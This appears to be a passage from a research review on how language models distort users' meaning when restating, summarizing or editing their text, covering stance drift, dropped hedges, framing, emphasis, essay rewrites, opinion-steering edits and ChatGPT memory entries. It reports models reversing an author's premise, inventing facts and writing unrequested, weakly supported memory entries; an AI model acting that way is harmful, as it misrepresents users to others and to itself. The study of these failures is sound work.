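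None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard instructions. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.686. For GPT-5.4, which is newer, the rate is:

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) ÷ 5 = 0.593

The table shows where GPT-5.4's other answers went.

| Assigned stance | Kept | Became extreme | Became milder | Switched sides | Left neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 0.2% | – |
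| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | – |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | – | – | 29.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 0.8% | 1.1% | – |
| Average | 59.3% | 32.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.9% |

Liu and colleagues use "polarization" for cases where a moderate view comes back as the extreme view on the same side. It was the most common kind of drift in seven of the nine models. In "deviation from neutrality", a neutral view comes back as an opinion. In "flipping", the view changes sides, which was rare for GPT-5.4 but made up 18% of all results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They noticed that models sometimes mistook a cautious argument that acknowledged the other side for an opposing one. Propositions containing words like "ban" also often caused trouble.

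The average score hides how different these failures are. GPT-5.4 kept speakers on the same side, or kept them neutral, about 92% of the time, which may be good enough for counting votes. The average also gives all five stances equal weight, though real users may not be spread so evenly. The same matrix would give a preservation rate of only 0.25 if 40% of users agreed, 40% disagreed and 20% were neutral, but 0.99 if they all held strong views. The matrix is more useful than the average, especially to someone who knows what opinions their users tend to hold.

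Most of the remedies Liu and colleagues tried hardly helped. GPT-4o mini started at 0.570, and its score moved by no more than 0.02 when they gave it examples, shuffled the answer options, had it name the stance before choosing its letter, or told it to check its work. With GPT-5.4, telling the model to check its work raised the score from 0.593 to 0.613, and telling it to check as an impartial reviewer would raised it to 0.637. Adding a medium amount of reasoning to the reviewer instruction brought the score to 0.775, the best result in the study. Most of that gain came from moderate stances, while neutral ones were preserved less often than before (60.7%, down from 72.1%). The study didn't test reasoning without the reviewer instruction, so the two may work only in combination.

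The design has a serious gap as a test of restatement because it includes nothing written or said by a person. The "speaker" is a letter standing for a stance, and the model makes up the argument. An assistant restating "I suppose I'd vote for the bus lane" could keep the words "I suppose", but the model in this study has no original wording to keep. People also find it hard to write an argument that supports something, but not strongly, in under 100 words, and the study has no human writers for comparison.

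The score also mixes errors in writing with errors in reading. To separate them, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the assigned stance was "agree", most readers thought all 20 arguments disagreed with the proposition. One argument opens by stating that AI should not be abandoned, so the model had argued for the wrong side. When the assigned stance was "disagree", most readers identified it correctly in all 20 arguments, but GPT-5.4 misread every one as "disagree strongly".

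Individual readers matched the majority label 74% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time. Each reader's own vote counted towards the majority, which slightly inflates the readers' score. More importantly, the comparison covered only one proposition, on which a model may behave unusually.

The matrix would suit restatements better if the test began with real messages. Writers would mark their own stance on the five-point scale, and each reader would mark the stance they found in either the message or the assistant's restatement. If readers of the message matched the writer's mark and readers of the restatement didn't, the error would come from the restatement.

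### Lost hedges

A restatement can make a stance stronger by dropping a hedge such as "I suppose" or "may". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models do this when they rewrite single sentences. In one example, a radiology report lists a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase names the disease as the cause.

If c(x) is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change in certainty is

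δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero. Classifiers that score one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without indicating which was the original. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two judgments differed on which text sounded more certain, the pair counted as a tie.

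The table gives the lowest and highest rates among five models.

| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding for a newspaper | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Journalists also drop hedges, but the same judge found changed certainty in only 23.9% of their news sentences about the same findings. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had more context and different aims. Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Llama 3.3, however, weakened radiology claims more often than it strengthened them.

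Bigger models weren't reliably better. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version. Repeated paraphrasing can increase the distortion. Haiku's paraphrases of radiology sentences sounded more certain than the originals in 20% of cases after one round, and in 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output. With scientific findings, nearly all the distortion occurred in the first round.

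When the models were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, distortion on the newspaper task fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so a developer who checked only the average change would think the problem was solved, although about four in ten rewrites still sounded either more certain or less certain than their source.

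People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge 240 pairs, agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge's verdicts correlated with the group's average verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The rates are therefore a decent estimate of how an average reader would react, but any single verdict is disputable.

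Nobody in this study was talking about themselves. A scientist uses "may" to report the state of the evidence, but someone who says "I suppose" about themselves can be expressing reluctance or politeness as well as doubt. Certainty also differs from degree. "I'm a bit embarrassed" is a fully certain statement about a mild feeling, so a check on certainty could miss a restatement that drops "a bit".

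A restatement can also strengthen a claim by dropping a quantity or changing the past tense to the present. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) counts both changes as broadening a scientific conclusion. An assistant might similarly restate a user's "I slept badly last week" as "the user sleeps badly". A model judge is more likely to notice such changes if its prompt includes specific questions about them. One checklist, in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), has six questions on certainty alone, including whether a summary leaves out words like "may" and whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact.

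### Two ways to count framing

Studies of framing measure different things. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's frame as its overall tone, which can be positive, neutral or negative. The researchers had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and used GPT-4o mini to label the tone of each source and summary. Their score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's.

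On average, the label changed in 21.86% of cases. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3-mini, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure doesn't describe current assistants. Most changes were to or from neutral. The label switched between positive and negative in at most 4% of any model's summaries of reviews and less than 1% of its summaries of interviews.

One published example raises doubts about the labels. A reviewer praises a tablet, lists its faults, then writes "I am returning the tablet" and "I am disappointed". The summary keeps both the praise and the return. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a framing change, but the summary seems a fair account of a review by someone who is sending the product back.

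Label errors could account for much of the 21.86%. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, it could report a change in up to 15% of pairs whose tone was the same (1 − 0.92² = 0.154). The rate of false changes is probably lower, because a model that mislabels a review is likely to mislabel its summary in the same way. Still, the two Llama models had change rates of just under 15% on reviews, so it is hard to tell how much of that change was real. Nobody checked the labels for the interviews.

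*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) uses a broader idea of framing. Its benchmark, FIFO, labels a summary "framed" if it presents the story through a recognizable interpretation, for example by using judgmental words, assigning blame or leaving something out, and "not framed" otherwise. In one example, a BBC article's own summary says that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, according to a study. A model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal". A tone label could easily miss this difference because both summaries report bad news.

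FIFO contains 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary, and the majority label was used. An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries by hand and consulted a second expert when unsure. Agreement between the models and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.616, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts didn't label the same summaries independently, so it is unclear how much more closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

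Pastorino and Moosavi use the expert labels to correct the models' counts. The experts called 77.8% of the summaries that the models had marked as framed "framed", and 16.3% of those that the models had marked as not framed. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary. If the models mark 60 out of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is:

(60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) ÷ 100 = 53.2%

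The correction gives better estimates for the whole collection, but it assumes that the models make mistakes at the same rate for every system and topic. It also means that no system can score below 16.3%, even if it never frames anything.

Many of the larger models framed more often than the people who wrote the BBC's summaries, both for political news, where the human rate was about 53%, and for health and science, where it was about 31%. Models trained specifically on BBC summaries framed less than the same models without that training.

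The main limitation of FIFO labels for checking restatements is that they describe only the summary. A framed summary of a framed article may be faithful. If a user writes that the landlord's behavior is a scandal, "scandal" belongs in the restatement, and a neutral version would misrepresent the user. The label is more useful if the checker applies it to both the user's text and the restatement, then asks whether the restatement contains the user's interpretation, the assistant's or none.

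Even then, people may not agree on which changes matter. Park and colleagues each relabelled 50 cases on which their model judges had disagreed. In 18 of these, both judges had seen a change but disagreed about whether the narrator's point of view justified it. The three researchers all agreed on only two of the 18. One accepted 15 of the changes as justified, and another accepted two. A framing score should therefore come with each judge's results, because an average would hide a disagreement this large.

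### How much space each point gets

A summary can also mislead by giving a minor point too much room. One suspected cause is position bias, where how well a model uses information depends on where it appears in the text. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes two forms. In lead bias, models give the beginning too much attention. In the "lost in the middle" effect, they use information at the beginning and end better than information in between.

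Alessa and colleagues tested for lead bias by cutting each source into thirds and using embeddings to measure the summary's similarity to each. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third, which happened in 5.94% of cases. But people often put their main point first, and a good summary of such a text should resemble its opening. The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by giving each third of a review an equal share of the summary's length, but this instead raised one model's bias score from 7.0% to 15.1%.

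A more convincing test of position bias is to change the order of the source and see whether the summary changes. Two studies did this and found no clear effect. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 models groups of news articles in four orders. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) varied the order of opinions from members of the public. Both studies reordered separate texts. Position bias within one user's message is harder to test, because reordering the sentences could change what the message means.

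A checker can measure emphasis by comparing each point's share of the summary with its share of the source. For example, a user might write 200 words about a flat they have just viewed, and the assistant might condense them to 40 for the user's partner.

| Topic | Words in source | Share of source | Words in summary | Share of summary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the bar downstairs | 120 | 60% | 10 | 25% | 0.4 |
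| The rent | 50 | 25% | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |
| The friendly landlord | 30 | 15% | 20 | 50% | 3.3 |

The ratio is a topic's share of the summary divided by its share of the source, so 1 means that the topic has kept its weight. Noise has lost more than half of its weight, and the landlord's weight has more than tripled. A single score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares: (35 + 0 + 35) ÷ 2 = 35 percentage points. That is how much of the summary would have to move to another topic to match the source. Even if every sentence in the summary were true, the partner would still expect a nice landlord rather than noise that disrupts sleep.

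Huang and colleagues use a similar comparison, which they call Ratio Fairness, to check whether summaries keep the mix of left, center and right in the original articles. They estimate each label's share of the summary from a classifier's confidence in that label. This is doubtful, because 60% confidence that a text leans left doesn't mean that 60% of the text leans left. They also report Equal Fairness, the gap between the largest and smallest shares, where a smaller gap is better.

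The two standards conflict. A summary of the flat that kept the original proportions would score perfectly on the first but have a gap of 45 points on the second, worse than the misleading summary's 25. For one person's message, proportion is the better starting point, because users don't want an assistant to give their passing remarks the same weight as their main complaint.

When a summary covers many speakers, it is harder to decide how much weight to give each view. *WARP* (2026) instructs its judge to treat a summary of public opinion as misleading if it gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. But a summary that gives a minority view little space can easily leave it out altogether. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 18 models summarized 1,000 opinions on tariffs, and an automatic judge scored how well each summary captured each person's view. Scores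 were up to 0.08 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people who thought they were in the minority. On a question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. These differences are small, and the judge's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48).

Counting words also assumes that people write most about what matters most to them. The user might have needed only one short sentence to mention that the bar plays music until three in the morning and 150 words to describe the kitchen, even if the music matters more to them. The user's own ranking is a better reference. They can divide 100 points among the topics in their message, instead of just underlining the important parts, and the checker can compare each topic's share of the summary with its points.

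## Testing rewrites of a user's own draft

When an assistant edits a draft, the user sends the result under their own name, so readers will attribute any change of meaning to the user. To test for such changes, a researcher needs drafts, an editing instruction, and something to compare the edited versions with, most obviously the original drafts. If the user asked only for corrections, the edited version should keep every claim and add none.

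This comparison works less well when the user wants a better essay. Authors change their own claims when they revise, so the user may want some new content. The test should then compare the model's edit with the revision the author would have made alone, which requires drafts that people revised without a model's help.

Another method doesn't need the author. The model makes an edit and then reverses it, which should restore the original document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports the damage from such round trips. Deletions accounted for 70–73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, where most of the rest was altered content. Checking only for missing passages would therefore overlook most of the damage done by the better models. The method works only for edits that can be undone, which excludes polishing an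 essay.

### Eighty-six essays and five instructions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' edits of essays with the writers' own revisions. The essays come from a collection described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). Eighty-six people, mostly students, each wrote an op-ed for or against self-driving cars. A few days later, they received an expert's comments and revised their essays at home. The essays predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Abdulhai and colleagues date them to 2021, and *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) had published results from them by May of that year.

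Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, using five instructions.

| Name in the study | What the model was told to do |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
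| Expansion | Expand on the ideas "with more detail and depth" |

The name "minimal" is misleading, because the instruction is for a complete rewrite and limits only the length. None of the five instructions includes a requirement to keep the meaning. The study therefore shows what models do when asked to revise, but it doesn't show them disobeying an instruction to leave the content alone.

The next table compares the authors' revisions with the models' general revisions, made with the expert's comments. Word divergence (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how much word frequencies differ between two texts. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and rises as the editor replaces more words. The researchers counted emotion words using a standard list that links words to emotions.

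| Change from the first draft | Authors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Word divergence | About 0.2–0.3 | 0.48 for Claude Haiku, nearly triple the authors' level for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | 40–60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | 57–90% more |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% | 37–54% more |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% | 24–38% more |

The "minimal" instruction didn't produce lighter edits. Claude Haiku's word divergence was 0.57 with that instruction, higher than when it could revise freely. Pronouns fell by 31–56%. Losing a pronoun doesn't always change the meaning, but in an op-ed "I" often marks a claim as the author's own experience or opinion. Counting emotion words from a list is a cruder measure, since "safe" counts the same even in "not safe".

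### What the distances measure

Abdulhai and colleagues turned every essay into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions to make maps, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the writers' own revisions are short and point in many directions, while those for the models' revisions are longer and nearly all point the same way, towards an area of the map that contains no human essay.

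Abdulhai and colleagues interpret these arrows as changes in meaning. Some surely are, but embeddings also respond to style. If a model made every essay more formal without changing any claims, the arrows could still all point in one direction. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions may exaggerate this, because it keeps the directions in which the essays differ most, and a strong house style could easily be one of them. The arrows may also miss changes in meaning, since the tests on negated sentences showed that reversing a claim may hardly move a text's embedding.

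The experts' comments make the results for grammar edits harder to interpret. According to Afrin and colleagues, the experts commented on argument quality and essay structure. One expert told a writer that the essay's "sequence of ideas is inconsistent". A model given this comment and asked to revise for grammar has conflicting instructions. GPT-5 mini's grammar edits produced an average shift of 0.042 on one of the maps with the comments and 0.013 without them, so the larger figure is poor evidence of what happens when a user asks only for a grammar check.

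The "minimal" instruction, however, produced large shifts even without the comments. On a map made with a different embedding model, GPT-5 mini's average shift without comments was 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrite, compared with 0.051 for grammar. So the size of the shift depends heavily on whether the model is asked to "revise for grammar" or "rewrite".

The writers' own revisions are also an imperfect standard. Kashefi and colleagues recorded many changes of content in them, including new claims, evidence and rebuttals, and the average essay grew from 516 to 568 words. A grammar edit should change less than that, so these revisions are the wrong comparison for one. For a general revision, the writers may have changed less than someone who asks a model for help would want. They had about an hour, and Kashefi and colleagues cite research showing that inexperienced writers mostly change wording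 and leave the main ideas alone.

The direction of a revision is more informative than its size. One essay about self-driving cars opens with a car crash that injured friends of the author's roommate. The first draft weighs both sides and ends with the author wary of the cars and unwilling to buy one. The author's own revision firmly opposes them, adding that they would eliminate jobs and make people less mindful. In GPT-5 mini's general revision, the author still refuses to buy one but supports "the continued development and careful integration" of the technology. Both revisions give the essay a clearer position, but the model's position differs from the author's.

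The model also invented facts about the crash. The draft describes the road as windy and slippery, but the general revision makes it icy and attributes the accident partly to impaired judgment. In the expanded version, the author remembers "laughing, distracted, in a rush" on the trip, although in the draft the author wasn't in the car. Even a user who wanted a livelier essay would be unlikely to want these errors, and a claim-by-claim comparison with the first draft would catch them all without embeddings.

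### A grammar edit that reversed a premise

In the study's clearest example of a changed argument, Claude Haiku edited the end of another essay for grammar.

| Part of the argument | Author's draft | Claude Haiku's edit |
|---|---|---|
| The transition | It would cause "lingering tension" | The tension would "last until production costs are reduced" |
| Premise | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
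| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready" | America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently" |

The author's sentence contained no grammatical mistake. The edit swaps the two sides of the comparison, so readers who would have learned that the disadvantages outweigh the advantages now learn that they don't. Both premises could be true if the advantages and disadvantages balanced exactly, so an entailment model might not label the new premise a contradiction, even though nobody would read the two sentences as equivalent.

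A check on the overall stance could also miss the change, because both versions conclude that America isn't ready. The author argued that self-driving cars aren't worth it at present. In the edited version, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. That alone is no reason to wait, but the edit adds one, which is that the cars must first be implemented efficiently. The edit also drops "perhaps", so the author now sounds surer of a conclusion based on reasoning they didn't give.

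Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed authors' conclusions, but they give examples rather than a count. A smaller change in another essay suggests a way to count such changes. The author had written that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5 mini's grammar edit weakened this to say that they are "likely to be" a hindrance "in the near term". The author kept the original sentence word for word when revising the draft after reading the expert's comments.

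Sentences like this are the best test material in the collection. An author who reconsidered a claim and left it alone almost certainly meant it, so there is no good reason for a model to change it. A tester could list the claims that appear in both of the author's drafts and count how many the model's edit preserves. This avoids penalizing the model for adding material where the author also saw a need for more.

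### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of these 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text (less than 40% by their own estimate, which the researchers checked against the transcripts), and the other 27 were heavy users.

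GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 34% or from 40% to 68%.

The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model made people's essays more neutral. Random assignment makes the 45 comparable with the 55, but the 27 heavy users selected themselves. People without much of an opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and if a heavy user was undecided, a neutral essay accurately states their view. The researchers asked participants beforehand about AI and their writing habits, but not about their views on the essay question.

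In one published transcript, a heavy user has the model write about objective evidence and subjective experience, then tells it, "Now reach a conclusion." The model replies that the relationship between them is "multifaceted". The user hasn't given an opinion, so the model hasn't overruled one in that step. A better experiment would ask people for their opinions first, then randomly assign some of them to have the model write most of the essay.

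Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. But the two groups reported about the same satisfaction with their essays and about the same difficulty writing them. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Still, a company that measures its writing assistant by user satisfaction might never learn about the loss of voice. A text can also be faithful without feeling like the user's own, since a user can recognize all its claims without recognizing the phrasing.

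### When readers judge the writer

In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK first rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person could edit the model's version. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, read the paragraphs and described the writers.

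Readers judged the same people to be 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, when AI had helped them write. The distortions were smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Averaged over 20 scales, including clarity and emotions, they were 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it, compared with 10.5 when it had only the rating.

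This seems to contradict the neutral essays about money, but the tasks were different. A model may well write a balanced essay when it receives a question without an opinion, whereas an opinion gives it a position to argue for. The direction of the distortion probably depends on how much the user tells the model, so a test should include short requests as well as finished drafts.

Readers answered separate questions about opinion and clarity, which at least partly avoids the problem of embeddings that mix style with meaning. But writers who seemed clearer also tended to seem more extreme, so some of the apparent extremity may come from better prose.

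That connection also makes the distortion hard to fix. In a later study, the researchers added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance. Extremity increased by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They had more success generating several paragraphs and using trained models to choose the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the increase to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Writers liked how clear and confident the usual AI versions made them seem, and the chosen paragraphs weakened both effects.

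### Which way the edits lean

If a model shifts everyone's expressed opinions in the same direction, it can change what people think the public believes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, looked for this directional bias in nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, on 13 contested topics. The models either improved short Twitter posts or wrote posts based on someone's argument. Unlike the prompts for the self-driving car essays, these prompts told the model to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

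The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). If x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited post, the bias is

β = y − x

For example, one user remarked sarcastically, with a feminist hashtag, that trying to improve the world for everybody apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the remark so that the user would "stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and call themselves "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, so β = 0.261. The edit kept the user on the same side but removed the sarcasm. A stance preservation rate would record only whether the stance category changed, while β also gives the direction of the change.

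The scores come from classifiers that compare a text's embedding with the average embeddings of posts for and against the topic. A score therefore measures the classifiers' confidence about which side a post is on, so a clearly worded post can get a more extreme score without expressing a stronger opinion. Averaging β over equal numbers of posts from each side helps isolate shifts in one direction, because greater clarity should raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores, and these changes should offset each other. The classifiers put about 87% of the original Twitter posts on the correct side.

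When Gemma 3 12B rewrote posts to improve them, it made them more favorable to feminism, abortion rights, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A simple political leaning can't explain this, since it favored both Clinton and Trump. It may be partly because models make posts more cheerful, and a cheerful post about a person tends to sound supportive.

The main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the original post's stance, because users would presumably reject them. These reversals were common on some topics. Gemma 3 12B turned 60.8% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favor, but only 0.4% of the posts in favor into posts against. For the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 18.8% and 0.9%. Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One user mocked the alarm over ice cracking in summer and added the hashtag "climatechangehoax".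 Ministral 3 8B turned this into a post about new research on thinning Arctic ice, with the hashtag "ClimateAction".

A model's stated opinions only partly predict these biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement about each topic, then compared the opinion it expressed with the bias in its edits. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in bias. Atheism was an exception, since the models expressed favorable opinions of it but tended to shift users' posts against it.

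The published examples suggest a possible reason why asking a model about atheism doesn't show how it will edit an atheist's joke. One user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma 3 12B produced a post saying that Jesus's story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Many of the atheist posts make fun of religion, and a model that makes them more polite may end up praising what they mocked. This explanation is only a guess, but testing how a model edits still requires giving it posts to edit.

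Tsirtsis and colleagues also show how to find the cause of a bias. They tested the prompt behind X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the model Grok gives readers background on a post. On abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the bias was no longer statistically significant. A developer could test an editing prompt the same way.

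### How small shifts add up

To study what happens when many people use the same editor, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the editor with a linear formula:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here x is the user's opinion and f(x) is the opinion that other people see. The editor pulls opinions towards a point ν (the Greek letter nu), and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the user's opinion survives. Suppose that m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, and that everyone starts with an opinion of 0.4, mildly against. Then

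f(0.4) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

The editor's one-off bias is 0.06, which few users would notice.

Next, people read each other's edited posts. In the model, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see. The weight on the original opinion, λ (lambda), measures how stubborn they are. With λ = 0.3, the first step gives

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.442

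People now hold an opinion of 0.442, and the editor moves that opinion up again in their next posts. After the second step they are at 0.466, and they eventually settle at about 0.495. Without the editor they would have stayed at 0.4, so the total shift is 0.095, about 1.6 times the one-off bias.

If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

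(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.44 = 1.59. If people are less stubborn, with λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.2 and the average opinion ends at 0.59, on the other side of the question. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83, so the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The network amplifies the bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which requires people to be fairly open to influence.

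Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, replacing the linear formula with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits. When 60% of users had the model edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio among many combinations of settings. The shift could still be small if the one-off bias was small.

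The simulation uses a real network, but the users' opinions and the way they change are simulated. The users always accept the edit, take every post at face value and keep averaging for 100 rounds. The first assumption has some support, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The others are harder to defend, because people ignore posts, argue with them and sometimes move further away from a view they dislike. Measuring the real effect would require data from a platform where many people use the same editor. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts, but it withdrew the button in 2026.

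## What memory entries and session summaries keep

A writer who dislikes an edit can return to the draft, but an assistant relying on a month-old memory entry, or an agent working from a summary of its own session, usually has no source to check. Any error in the restatement carries over into every later step.

### How ChatGPT writes memory entries

Most of the public evidence comes from ChatGPT's saved memories, a feature that OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, dates to April 2024. During a conversation, the model can call a tool named "bio" and pass it a short text such as "User likes Nirvana." The tool stores the text, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. Dash and colleagues found these entries in donated chat histories by searching for the tool's confirmation message, then looked up the user message just before it. Of their 80 participants, 65 had entries, about 32 each on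 average.

The researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to count how many entries users had asked for. Only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) followed a request, so ChatGPT apparently wrote the other 96% without one. A keyword search will miss requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", but it would have to miss hundreds of them to lower that share substantially.

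A larger sample gives nearly the same figure. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analyzed 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, with histories up to February 2026. They searched for phrases in four languages, allowing for typos, and still found no request for 95.36% of the entries.

Entries that users didn't ask for may be welcome because they save users from repeating themselves, but the model chooses both the fact and the words. Someone who writes "remember that I'm allergic to nuts" has chosen the fact and most of the words. Users may also not notice an unrequested entry, because ChatGPT didn't show its "memory updated" notice every time when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature themselves.

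Many entries also record the user's state of mind. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it identified such information in 52% of them. Most of it concerned desires and preferences, but some concerned emotions, as in "User has been feeling lonely at times".

### How well users' words support the entries

With the fullest context, GPT-4o's ratings on the five-point support scale were:

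| Support level | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5, stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| 3, inferred | 14% |
| 2, weakly supported | 5% |
| 1, unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Most entries are therefore fair restatements. But 9% had weak support or none, which is about three entries for each person who had any. Some of these may still be true, but others are guesses like "User likes Nirvana."

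In another weakly supported case, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer and photographer. The entry records that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The user didn't name a new job in the message, so this one presumably came from ChatGPT's reply. The entry would still record the change as settled if the user disliked the suggestion and never came back to it.

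Dash and colleagues give a more favorable headline figure, describing 84% of the entries as directly grounded in the user's context. They measured the share of each entry's words that also appear in a comparison text, then averaged it over all entries, so the figure doesn't mean that 84% of entries passed a test. It also depends heavily on the comparison text.

| Text used for comparison | Average word overlap | Average support rating |
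|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% | 3.4 |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Those messages plus entries already stored from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The fullest history, including entries from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The last two rows count ChatGPT's own earlier entries as part of the user's context. For example, only one of the three words in "User likes Nirvana" appears in "Give me bands like Nirvana", so the overlap is 33%. If ChatGPT had stored "User likes jazz" a month earlier, "user" and "likes" would also match and the overlap would rise to 100%, although the user would have given no further evidence of liking Nirvana.

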